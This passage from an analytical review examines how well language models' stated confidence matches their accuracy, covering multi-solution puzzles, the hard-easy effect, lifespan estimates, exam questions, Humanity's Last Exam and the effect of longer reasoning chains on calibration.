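| Subset-sum, median confidence | 92.13 | 33.33 | 71.68 | 66.67 |
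| Subset-sum, voting | 72.75 | 51.40 | 65.43 | 48.60 |

Voting increased timetabling recall fivefold and used about 32 times as much computation. The researchers also say it improved calibration, because ECE fell by 13 points. But recall rose by almost 40 points, so ECE would have fallen much further if confidence had stayed at 87%. The ECE with voting is worse than that of a model that always reports 100% confidence.

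For that to happen, some groups of replies must have been underconfident and others extremely overconfident. At least 7 of the 64 points of ECE for timetabling must come from underconfidence. Alternatively, the researchers may have calculated ECE differently for voting. They don't explain how they turned the weighted confidences of many solutions into one confidence for the whole list, so it's unclear whether the voting figures measure the same thing as the others.

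The median method doubled recall on timetabling, which is also puzzling. If a reply's confidence had nothing to do with its recall, picking the reply with median confidence should give about the same recall as picking any other. Many single replies may have run out of tokens before the model listed anything. If those replies counted as zero recall but had no confidence to rank, the median method would skip them. This would also help explain why pooling raised precision on timetabling, even though it adds every reply's errors to the list. Counting the replies that hit the token limit would show whether this explanation is right.

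Pooling also shows how much the replies overlap. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of containing any given timetable, 32 replies together would contain about 97% of the timetables, but they contained half. Either the model kept finding the same solutions, or it found none for many of the problems in any of its 32 replies.

*Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports a related result for small puzzle-solving networks that are not language models. It tested several on versions of the eight queens puzzle, where the solver places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. The networks that always follow the same reasoning path on a given puzzle became less accurate as the number of valid solutions grew, and refining that path for longer never led them to the other solutions. A network with randomness in its reasoning found more solutions as the number of parallel samples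 rose from 1 to 20. The paper attributes the difference to training, where puzzles with several solutions give a network conflicting targets that it has to reduce to one output.

### Creative tasks

To see whether the pattern extends beyond puzzles, the researchers ran Qwen3-8B on NoveltyBench, a set of creative tasks with no fixed list of answers. They measured performance in two ways: the usefulness of the replies and the share that were distinct. With thinking on, usefulness rose from 41.12% to 48.34% and its ECE fell from 53.87 to 47.33 points. The share of distinct replies rose from 36.80% to 45.20% and its ECE fell from 65.73 to 56.13 points.

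These results point the same way as MuSoBench's but add little evidence that thinking lowers confidence. Usefulness rose by 7.2 points and its ECE fell by 6.5, so better replies could explain the whole drop in ECE. If the model was overconfident in every group, its mean confidence was about 95% with and without thinking. NoveltyBench also can't test completeness, because nobody can list every good story.

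### The cognitive-rigidity hypothesis

Guan and colleagues propose that models become overconfident when their reasoning settles too early on a few paths. They call this cognitive rigidity and look for signs of it in the model's attention. As a language model writes each token, every layer draws on earlier tokens and gives each one a share of its attention. Attention entropy measures how widely those shares are spread, using the same formula as semantic entropy but with logarithms to base 2. The paper's graphs range from 3 bits, the entropy of attention divided equally among 8 tokens, to 6 bits, the entropy when it is divided equally among 64.

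The researchers compared entropy across the layers of Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off. In the shallow layers, up to about layer 10, the two settings started with different entropy but soon converged. In layers 15 to 30, which the researchers call the core reasoning layers, entropy was higher with thinking on. Around layer 35, it was lower with thinking on. They interpret the higher entropy in the middle layers as evidence that long reasoning keeps more paths open, and the lower entropy in the deep layers as evidence that it then settles on an answer more decisively.

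The heading above this analysis contradicts it by associating reduced overconfidence with "low attention entropy in core reasoning layers, indicating cognitive rigidity", while the text and the graph's caption both report higher entropy. The heading is almost certainly a mistake, but it is in both versions of the paper. In the conference version, two of the three graphs are also labelled "Layer 25", although the caption lists layers 5, 25 and 35.

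Even with the slip corrected, the evidence for the hypothesis is weak. The graphs cover only the first 1,000 tokens, less than 5% of the output limit. By then a model with thinking off may already be filling in a table of courses and rooms, while a model with thinking on is still working in prose. The two kinds of text could produce different attention patterns even if neither model has ruled out any solutions. The interpretation is also flexible, since it treats high entropy as openness in the middle layers and as uncertainty in the deep ones. The researchers also didn't change the entropy to see whether confidence would change with it.

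They cite work by Cui and colleagues for treating attention entropy as a measure of diversity. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead connects that work with policy entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. A model can attend to many earlier tokens and still be nearly certain of the next one, so the two measures can differ.

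*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose output entropy collapsed more during reinforcement learning were also more miscalibrated. That supports a link between narrow outputs and poorly calibrated confidence. But developers use this kind of training to produce long-reasoning models, so the finding is also some evidence against the idea that those models are the flexible ones.

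Rigidity is easier to measure from answers than from attention. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removes clues from logic puzzles until two, three or four solutions remain, then samples a model's answer repeatedly and compares the share of the most common solution with the share expected by chance. With two solutions and 32 valid answers, choosing evenly at random would give the more common one about 57% of the time, so only a share well above that suggests a preference. The paper describes the outputs as concentrated, but the alternatives as still recoverable. Applying the same measure to MuSoBench's 32 replies per problem would test the hypothesis more directly, particularly if it included checking whether the problems with the most repetition also had the highest confidence.

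### Comparing models as people use them

Only the Qwen pair uses the same weights for short and long reasoning, so any difference within the other two pairs could come from longer reasoning, different training, or both. Guan and colleagues reply that they are comparing each paradigm "as deployed in practice", not isolating the effect of a prompt or a training method.

This is a good defence of the comparison. Someone deciding between gpt-4o-mini and o4-mini is choosing between whole models, and on these tasks o4-mini has a far smaller gap between confidence and recall. But it doesn't support the researchers' further claim that longer reasoning makes confidence more cautious. The best evidence for that claim comes from the Qwen pair and the reasoning chains the researchers cut short. Both support a modest effect, in models that remained badly overconfident.

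The best-supported finding is that, in all three pairs, the short-reasoning model returned a small part of the solution set and stated high confidence in its answer. A user who took that confidence to mean the list was complete would be badly misled. The finding that its confidence stays high on harder problems is less secure, because high confidence would be justified if the model was rating whether the solutions it listed were valid, and precision stayed high too. Repeating the test but asking the model what share of all the solutions it expects to have found would remove this doubt and show how much of the overconfidence comes from the wording of the question.

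## Single-answer tests with graded difficulty

When a question has one right answer, confidence in an answer can only mean confidence that it is correct. This removes the main doubt about MuSoBench, where a model may have been rating whether the answers it listed were valid, not whether the list was complete. Psychologists tested people with single-answer questions decades before anyone tested language models with them, and found that people's confidence changes too little with difficulty. Most tests of models have found the same, although some models do much better than others.

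### The hard-easy effect in people

In a typical experiment, people judge whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, then rate how sure they are on a scale from 50% (a guess) to 100%. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on questions where fewer than about 75% of answers were correct, and underconfident on easier ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson wrote in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000) that many of their colleagues regarded it as the main finding of calibration research.

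It looks like a special weakness in judging hard questions, but it appears whenever confidence responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. Suppose that across difficulty levels

confidence = a + b × accuracy.

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

overconfidence = a − (1 − b) × accuracy.

If b is below 1, each point of accuracy lost on harder questions adds 1 − b points of overconfidence. Overconfidence turns into underconfidence as accuracy rises past a / (1 − b). Someone who picks confidence ratings at random between 50% and 100% averages 75% at every level of difficulty, so a is 75% and b is 0. That person would be overconfident below 75% accuracy and underconfident above it, which is the crossover Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found.

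### Regression to the mean

In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) argued that random error in people's judgments explains why two lines of research had reached opposite conclusions about human confidence. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, an effect called regression to the mean. The hardest questions have the lowest accuracy, so confidence on them tends to be closer to the middle.

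Suppose a solver has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 100 easy questions and a 50% chance for each of 100 hard ones. It recognises whether a question is easy or hard 80% of the time. It states 90% confidence when it judges a question easy and 50% when it judges it hard. We can group the same 200 answers in two ways.

| Grouping | Group | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
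| By true difficulty | Easy | 82% | 90% | −8 points |
| By true difficulty | Hard | 58% | 50% | +8 points |
| By stated confidence | 90% | 90% | 82% | +8 points |
| By stated confidence | 50% | 50% | 58% | −8 points |

When the answers are grouped by difficulty, they show a hard-easy effect with b = 0.6, so confidence seems to vary too little with difficulty, yet it looks too extreme when the same answers are grouped by stated confidence. If the solver corrected for how often it misjudges difficulty, it would state 82% and 58% and be perfectly calibrated. But its average confidence on hard questions would rise to 63%, and b would fall to 0.36. So a solver that can't always tell how hard a question is will show some hard-easy effect even if it is perfectly calibrated.

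Juslin and colleagues add two other causes of the hard-easy effect. Errors at the ends of the scale can only go one way, so a person who is certain can only err downwards. Chance errors in measured accuracy also flatten the slope. When the researchers corrected for both in a review of experiments with two-choice general knowledge questions, the effect almost disappeared.

The regression argument can explain overconfidence on hard questions without vanity or a failure specific to hard questions. It also means that a test made up entirely of hard questions will find overconfidence in almost any solver with b below 1. But a user who sees 60% confidence in an answer with a 20% chance of being right is misled by 40 points whether the cause is bias or noise. The argument is also a weak excuse when the question makes its difficulty obvious, because the solver then has much less to be mistaken about.

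### LifeEval: difficulty that the model can see

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, their lifespan test, so that the difficulty is obvious. Each of its 808 questions gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider margin is clearly easier to meet, and the rest of the task stays the same.

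The true chance comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess g and a margin of r years,

true chance = Σ P(survives to age i) × P(dies at age i, having reached it), for i from g − r to g + r.

Averaged over all questions, the best possible guess has a 56.8% chance of falling within the margin. Ten of the eleven models came close, averaging between 53.0% and 54.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 48.4%. Since nearly all the models guessed about equally well, the differences in their calibration come almost entirely from their confidence.

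With a margin of one year, the models' guesses had an average 9.6% chance of being right, but their mean confidence was 34.2%. With a margin of 20 years, the average chance was 92.0% and mean confidence was 80.5%. Narrowing the margin from 20 years to one thus lowered confidence by 46 points and the true chance by 82. A straight line through these two points has a slope b of 0.56, and it shows overconfidence where the true chance is below about 66% and underconfidence where it is higher.

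Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation for the overconfidence, but linear noise cut off at the end of the scale seems too small to explain all of it. Suppose a model's underlying estimate is the correct 9.6%, its replies vary around that with a standard deviation of 30 points, and it reports anything below zero as 0%. Its mean confidence would be about 17%, which accounts for only 8 of the 25 points of overconfidence. Random errors in measuring accuracy can't contribute, because the life tables give the true probability exactly.

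Models also differ widely, which the averages don't show. The hard-easy coefficient in the table is roughly 1 − b, so lower is better. The next two columns are from a check for memorised life tables, and the last column is accuracy on the law school logic puzzles.

| Model | Mean confidence, % | Hard-easy coefficient | Replies with strong signs of the tables, % | Coefficient on replies with no signs | Logic puzzles, % correct |
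|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Labelled reasoning* | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2 | 0.053 | 71.5 | 0.053 (45 replies) | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4 | 0.092 | 71.0 | 0.080 (35) | 96.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.1 | 0.180 | 0.1 | 0.177 (692) | 41.9 |
| o3 | 54.1 | 0.189 | 50.1 | 0.412 (36) | 96.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8 | 0.327 | 0.3 | 0.264 (483) | 45.3 |
| *Labelled chat* | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 0.192 | 34.9 | 0.238 (261) | 96.5 |
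| GPT-4o | 59.8 | 0.604 | 0.0 | 0.598 (706) | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.7 | 0.782 | 0.7 | 0.768 (709) | 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 0.874 | 7.5 | 0.875 (238) | 38.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 0.941 | 9.9 | 0.896 (252) | 33.7 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8 | 0.996 | 0.0 | 0.990 (731) | 29.1 |

These coefficients average 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3 is the extreme case, with confidence that averaged about 80% and barely changed with the margin. GPT-4o's confidence was only 5 points too high on average, but its coefficient was 0.604, so substantial errors in both directions partly cancelled out.

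Stated confidence also correlated more strongly with the true chance for the reasoning models, averaging 0.94 compared with 0.48 for the other models. The low coefficients are the stronger evidence, because a correlation doesn't measure whether confidence falls by enough.

### Had the models memorised the life tables?

The life tables are public, so a model could have learned them in training. Michael and colleagues searched the written reasoning in 8,261 replies for words that might indicate knowledge of the tables. The search flagged 75.6% of them, but many only mentioned life expectancy in general terms. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each reply used specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence in 22.3% of replies, weak evidence in 26.9% and none in 50.7%.

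When the researchers kept only the replies with no such evidence, the average coefficients were nearly the same as before, at 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models. These averages are only partly reassuring, because just 35 to 45 of 751 replies remained for each of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and o3's coefficient more than doubled. The remaining questions can be easier or harder than the full set. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average true chance rose from 53.5% to 66.3%. A model could also have used the tables without quoting them.

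The two Claude Sonnet models are the strongest evidence that a model can do well without reciting the tables, because they had hundreds of replies left and their coefficients stayed low.

### Was Claude thinking?

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 are hybrid models, which can run with or without thinking. Michael and colleagues group them with the reasoning models because Anthropic markets them that way, but don't say whether thinking was on. Their scores on the logic puzzles suggest it was off. The two models got 41.9% and 45.3% right, close to GPT-4o's 36.0%, while the other three reasoning models got over 95%. The prompt limited written reasoning to 100 words, which would hold back a model that couldn't think separately before answering.

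The temperature setting supports the same conclusion. The researchers used a temperature of 0 for every model except o3, and Anthropic's interface didn't allow that setting with extended thinking on. Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to be mislabelled in the opposite direction, as a chat model, since its score of 96.5% on the puzzles suggests that it was thinking.

Moving these three models to the other group makes the average coefficient 0.13 for the four models that were probably thinking and 0.67 for the seven that probably weren't. The difference is harder to interpret because these four also used values from the life tables most often. Their advantage may come from recalling the tables, having room to add up the probabilities, or both. The Claude Sonnet models had coefficients of 0.18 and 0.33, apparently without thinking, so extended thinking isn't necessary for confidence to respond to difficulty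 on this test.

Their success didn't carry over to logic puzzles. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated 80.9% confidence on average and was overconfident by 39 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 was overconfident by 26. On LifeEval, a model can work out how predictable a stranger's death is from facts about the population, but on a logic puzzle it has to judge whether its own reasoning has gone wrong. A low coefficient on LifeEval therefore doesn't show that a model's confidence will fall when problems exceed its ability.

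Overconfidence mostly rose with difficulty across the other question sets too. Averaged over the eleven models, accuracy was 96% on science questions and 94% on reading comprehension, where the models were underconfident by 5 and 12 points. Accuracy was 82% on true-or-false trivia and 59% on the logic puzzles, where they were overconfident by 10 and 25 points. These sets also differ in subject and format, which is the problem LifeEval was meant to avoid.

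### School, college and expert questions

Xu and colleagues studied the same effect on exam questions, where difficulty depends on the model's knowledge. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B on nine sets of multiple-choice questions, covering physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. The high school and college questions came from the benchmark MMLU. The expert questions came from GPQA, which was written by people who had a doctorate or were studying for one.

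School level was an unreliable measure of difficulty for models. Claude 3 got 48.7% of the high school physics questions right and 52.0% of the college ones. The researchers therefore also graded difficulty by actual accuracy, and on both scales the models' confidence varied only weakly with difficulty.

They compared this with human results from *The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008), which found that people overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones. The models erred in the same directions, but people's confidence responded more to difficulty. The comparison is loose because Moore and Healy's original questions weren't available and the models answered different ones, which could explain some of the difference.

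The researchers also told the models to answer as an expert, as a layman or as a randomly chosen person. The models were more confident when answering as experts and less confident as laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Descriptions of race, gender and age also shifted the confidence of Claude 3 and Llama-3-70B without much effect on their answers. So a sentence in the prompt unrelated to the questions can change a model's confidence, even though a 50-point drop in accuracy may change it only slightly.

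### Estimating before answering

Their remedy, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation (AFCE), separates the estimate from the answers. In one prompt, the model gets ten questions and, without answering them, estimates how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10. In a separate prompt, it gives the ten answers as letters only. An estimate of 6 counts as 60% confidence for that group of ten.

AFCE reduced the ECE of all three models. Averaged over the nine sets, it fell from 23.2 to 13.2 points for GPT-4o, from 33.2 to 13.8 for Claude 3 and from 27.0 to 14.5 for Llama-3-70B, compared with an ordinary prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence together. (The paper credits GPT-4o with a 58.4% reduction, but its figures for individual sets show that this was Claude 3's. The averages for the two models appear to have been swapped, and GPT-4o's reduction was 43%.)

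A better comparison is a prompt that has the model answer the same ten questions and then estimate its score, because it uses the same groups and 0-to-10 scale. With that prompt, ECE averaged 17.9 points for GPT-4o, 38.7 for Claude 3 and 24.7 for Llama. AFCE still had a lower ECE on all three, so the gain doesn't come only from asking about ten questions at once.

Lower ECE could come from lower confidence everywhere rather than from confidence that responds more to difficulty. Xu and colleagues don't tabulate the mean confidence of these three models, but it can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. This limits how far confidence can have fallen between high school biology, one of the easiest sets, and expert physics, one of the hardest.

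| Model | Ordinary prompt: fall in accuracy | Ordinary prompt: fall in confidence | AFCE: fall in accuracy | AFCE: fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5 points | at most 11.0 | 53.4 points | at least 26.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.8 | at most 7.5 | 61.7 | at least 33.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.0 | at most 10.1 | 54.0 | at least 27.0 |

Confidence fell by at most about a fifth as much as accuracy with the ordinary prompt, and by at least about half as much with AFCE. The limits for the ordinary prompt assume that the models were overconfident in every confidence group on expert physics, which is likely when accuracy is below 45% and confidence is above 80%. The researchers report a clear improvement in sensitivity only for GPT-4o, but all three models improved on these two sets. The sets differ in subject as well as level, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of difficulty.

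On easy questions, AFCE often made calibration worse. Llama-3-70B got 90% of college biology questions right with either prompt, but AFCE raised its ECE from 1.4 to 17.1 points, and Claude 3's from 4.2 to 17.1. The researchers acknowledge that AFCE may cause underconfidence on easy tasks. On hard tasks, substantial overconfidence remained. When they tried AFCE on four other models, average confidence on expert physics was still 19 to 37 points above accuracy.

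GPT-4o also answered 100 open-ended questions from each of two factual tests, Natural Questions and the harder SimpleQA. With the ordinary prompt, its accuracy fell from 74% on Natural Questions to 31% on SimpleQA, but its confidence rose from 77% to 87%. With AFCE, accuracy fell from 74% to 36%, and confidence fell further, from 75% to 25%. The paper gives an ECE of 6 points for AFCE on SimpleQA, which can't be right, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, here 11 points. The AFCE result is still the paper's clearest case of confidence responding to difficulty.

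The reason AFCE works is uncertain. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer takes over the model's processing and leaves it with a standard level of confidence, but they didn't test this. A model might also be more cautious when it has no answer of its own to rate. AFCE gives one number for ten questions, so it can't identify which of them the model will get wrong.

It also depends on the model's ability to judge difficulty from the wording, and some evidence suggests that newer models do this poorly. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of graduate economics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. The models could pick out the very hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings barely tracked their success rates. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on the problems the models had rated as easy.

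### Newer models on hard questions

Most of the models above date from 2025 or earlier. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares twelve models on a standard set of tasks and a hard one, using several measures of self-assessment. One measure converts a model's rating of the effort a task needs into an estimate of its success. The gap between this estimate and accuracy shifted towards overconfidence on the hard tasks for all twelve models, by 3 to 24 points and by 13 on average. Claude was the least overconfident on the hard tasks, where it was still 6 points underconfident, compared with 17 on the standard ones. These shifts are in the direction of the hard-easy effect, although an effort rating isn't a stated confidence.

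The main public results for the best models of 2026 come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard gives each model's accuracy and its root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, based on stated confidence. RMS calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence groups, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE.

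When the exam first came out, all the models tested had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80 points. The table shows some later results, with model names from the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* and an earlier copy of that article. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the RMS calibration error, so accuracy plus that error is the highest the mean confidence could have been.

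| Model | Accuracy, % | RMS calibration error, points | Highest possible mean confidence, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |

Calibration error is lower for the more accurate models, but the limits in the last column show no clear trend. If actual confidence is near these limits, as it would be for a model that is overconfident by a similar amount in every group, then confidence stayed around 80% to 97% and the error fell mostly because the models got more questions right.

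Accuracy doesn't determine calibration, though. Another entry on the leaderboard gets 46.5% right, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its calibration error is only 20 points, so its mean confidence can't have been above 67%. The most accurate entry with a reported calibration error gets 54.8% right and has an error of 39 points. In the August 2025 version, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* listed 25.3% as the highest accuracy, with a calibration error of 50 points. The top accuracy therefore more than doubled in about a year, while the leading model's calibration error fell by about a fifth.

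The way the questions were chosen inflates some of these errors. According to Scale Labs, the organisers considered a question only if several leading models had answered it wrongly or, if it was multiple choice, had done no better than chance. Selecting questions that models failed makes even a calibrated model look overconfident. The effect should be largest for the models used to filter the questions and smaller for later models. Juslin and colleagues found that people were also more overconfident on questions selected by researchers than on representative samples of questions, even after allowing for difficulty.

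The answer key is another source of error. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly replicated this, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*. When the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer is scored as overconfident. The Center for AI Safety maintains a corrected version of the exam, HLE-Rolling, which it last updated in September 2026.

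The exam has only one difficulty level, so even with a perfect answer key it can show that a model is overconfident on hard questions, but not whether the model's confidence fell as questions got harder. A model that states 80% confidence on the exam may state 99% on high school biology, or 80% on everything. Running the same models with the same confidence prompt on an easier set of questions would distinguish these two cases.

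## Whether reasoning for longer improves calibration

Some researchers have found that longer reasoning makes a model's confidence more accurate, and others that it makes the model overconfident, but they don't all make the same comparison. Some compare models trained for long reasoning with ordinary models. Some compare problems on which a model wrote a long chain of thought with problems on which it wrote a short one. Others vary the amount of reasoning on the same problem, which is the only way to isolate the effect of length on confidence.

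### Long chains come with hard problems

Models write more when a problem is hard, which is why solution length predicted difficulty so well in Bao and colleagues' tests. So if a model is less confident after long chains of reasoning, the difficulty of the problems may be the whole reason.

Suppose a model works on three groups of problems, and a researcher can make it state its confidence after any number of tokens. The table shows invented results in percent. Bold marks the point where the model would have stopped on its own.

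| Problems | Accuracy at any length | Confidence after 1,000 tokens | After 4,000 | After 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | **90** | 93 | 96 |
| Medium | 70 | 75 | **78** | 81 |
| Hard | 40 | 55 | 58 | **61** |

On each group of problems, extra reasoning raises confidence by 6 points. On the hard problems this makes calibration worse, because overconfidence grows from 15 points to 21. A researcher who lets the model decide when to stop sees only the bold numbers, in which confidence falls from 90% to 61% as the chains get longer. That drop can make reasoning seem to make the model more cautious.

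A model's confidence could also affect how long it reasons. If it stops reasoning once it is confident, its longest chains will be the ones on which its confidence stayed low.

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared chains of different lengths on two sets of science questions. Accuracy and stated confidence were both lower for longer chains, most clearly for DeepSeek-R1. ECE hardly changed with length up to 10,000 tokens. Beyond that, it rose modestly for the smaller models but not for DeepSeek-R1, whose confidence had dropped further. So on the problems with the longest chains, the smaller models' confidence didn't fall enough to match their accuracy. These results can't show whether stopping sooner would have improved or worsened those models' calibration, and neither can the link that Guan and colleagues found between longer chains and lower confidence.

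### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two of these, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test recall of facts, and the other four contain multiple-choice questions that need more reasoning. Each model stated its confidence by picking one of ten named classes, each with a percentage range.

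The reasoning models did better on every reported measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. This slightly overstates their advantage, because the count leaves out ECE on the multiple-choice sets, which would add a fourth exception. The results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking on, are also identical to three decimal places on all six sets, so one model's results were probably copied over the other's by mistake. If we drop one of them and count ECE, the reasoning models still did better in 26 of 30 comparisons, which is a strong result.

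The recall sets are the most informative, because reasoning hardly changed accuracy on them. One of the reasoning models, R1-Distill, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on long chains of thought. On TriviaQA, its accuracy was close to that of the ordinary Qwen2.5 (72.7% compared with 71.8%), but its ECE was much lower (4.2 points compared with 12.9). On NonambigQA, it was slightly less accurate than Qwen2.5, but its ECE was again lower (19.5 points compared with 29.7).

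NonambigQA is also much harder than TriviaQA, so comparing the two gives a rough test of whether confidence tracks difficulty. Yoon and colleagues don't tabulate mean confidence, but accuracy and ECE again limit how far it can have fallen. The table gives the largest possible fall from TriviaQA to NonambigQA, in points, assuming the models were overconfident in every confidence group on NonambigQA.

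| Pair | Ordinary: fall in accuracy | Ordinary: fall in confidence | Reasoning: fall in accuracy | Reasoning: fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill | 20.1 | at most 3.3 | 23.6 | at most 8.3 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 17.4 | at most 1.2 | 25.4 | at most 7.4 |
| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep | 20.4 | at most 3.2 | 23.5 | at most 5.1 |
| Qwen3, thinking off and on | 20.7 | at most 0.6 | 22.6 | at most 5.9 |

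(The Qwen3 row comes from a second version of the experiment, without the duplicated results, in which the models saw the names of the classes but no percentages.)

If the actual falls are near these limits, the reasoning model's confidence responded more to difficulty in every pair. But at best, it still fell only about a third as much as accuracy did. Yoon and colleagues also note that reasoning models rarely report confidence below 55%.

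The advantage in calibration depends partly on how the models express their confidence. When the researchers asked for a plain number instead of a class, the reasoning model had the lower ECE on NonambigQA in only one of the four pairs. The reasoning model GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 30.6 points, against 21.7 for GLM-4. AUROC was still higher for the reasoning model in every pair on both sets, so reasoning consistently helped models rank their right answers above their wrong ones.

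### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers can train a model to reason by fine-tuning it on reasoning chains from a stronger model, by rewarding it for correct answers (reinforcement learning), or by both in turn. Zeng and colleagues compared these stages. The Skywork model they tested is R1-Distill with added reinforcement learning on mathematics. They also compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, although R1 isn't simply V3 with more training.

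Each model could write up to 32,000 tokens and gave its confidence as a percentage. The table gives accuracy in percent, then ECE in percentage points. AIME is a mathematics competition, SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions in many subjects, and the LiveBench results cover only its logic puzzles. SimpleQA and FreshQA test factual knowledge.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Skywork-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
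|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 9.7 / 75.2 | 65.7 / 24.0 | 51.3 / 18.3 | 23.0 / 57.0 | 68.0 / 13.6 |
| GPQA | 39.4 / 41.1 | 62.6 / 21.7 | 63.6 / 17.4 | 48.5 / 35.4 | 68.7 / 8.2 |
| SuperGPQA | 31.2 / 44.6 | 48.1 / 35.2 | 50.4 / 29.8 | 39.3 / 42.7 | 60.3 / 16.0 |
| LiveBench | 42.7 / 47.2 | 73.3 / 15.2 | 84.7 / 7.4 | 50.0 / 38.9 | 89.3 / 8.1 |
| SimpleQA | 5.3 / 62.3 | 7.3 / 70.2 | 6.8 / 62.4 | 21.4 / 51.5 | 29.7 / 32.4 |
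| FreshQA | 35.2 / 43.8 | 36.3 / 48.3 | 36.2 / 44.2 | 52.4 / 35.6 | 53.5 / 29.9 |

On the four reasoning tests, ECE fell with fine-tuning and again with reinforcement learning. Higher accuracy explains much of the drop, but not all. On AIME, Skywork was 14 points less accurate than R1-Distill and still had a lower ECE. Skywork's mean confidence was at most 69.6%. R1-Distill's was 89.7% if it was overconfident in every confidence group, so reinforcement learning seems to have lowered confidence by at least 20 points. That estimate is rough because it is based on only 60 AIME problems.

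On the factual tests, fine-tuning made calibration worse, and reinforcement learning then brought it back to roughly its original level. Only the much larger DeepSeek-R1 was clearly better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart.

Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only for questions that the model attempted, so it also misses a change in how often the models declined to answer. Over SimpleQA and FreshQA together, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 questions, R1-Distill 76 and Skywork 63. When R1-Distill attempted questions that Qwen2.5 had declined, it got 3.7% of them right, with an ECE of 71.7 points. Saying "I don't know" is the most useful way for a model to lower its confidence on hard questions, and the smaller reasoning models had almost stopped doing it.

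As with LifeEval's reasoning and chat models, the better calibration could come from different training instead of longer reasoning.

### Stopping the chain early

Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting each reasoning chain at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its length, and having the model give its answer and confidence at each point. Every question counts equally at every point, so the later points don't contain a larger share of hard questions. They did this only on the recall sets, where accuracy stays fairly steady when a model stops early.

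The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as their chain of thought got longer, except that Qwen3's ECE had no significant trend. The ordinary models' calibration mostly had no clear trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

On NonambigQA, R1-Distill's ECE fell from 35.9 points with no reasoning to 19.5 with the full chain, while its accuracy rose only from 45.7% to 49.1%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level in both conditions, its mean confidence fell from about 82% to 69%. This is good evidence that reasoning can make a model more cautious, since the weights and the questions were the same.

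To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, the researchers edited R1-Distill's chains and had it answer again. One question asks which country has the Order of the Elephant as its highest order. The original chain starts with Denmark, considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, and returns to Denmark. The edited chain keeps only the reasons for Denmark. Edits like this raised ECE on NonambigQA to 34.1 points, almost as high as with no reasoning. Removing the part where the model explicitly assessed its confidence had little effect on ECE, which was 18.7 points.

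The edit also removed every reason to doubt the answer, so the model rated its answer on one-sided evidence. The result shows that confidence depends on the alternatives in the chain, but it doesn't show that a longer chain would contain more useful alternatives. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to continue by adding "Wait," to the end of finished chains, calibration didn't reliably improve.

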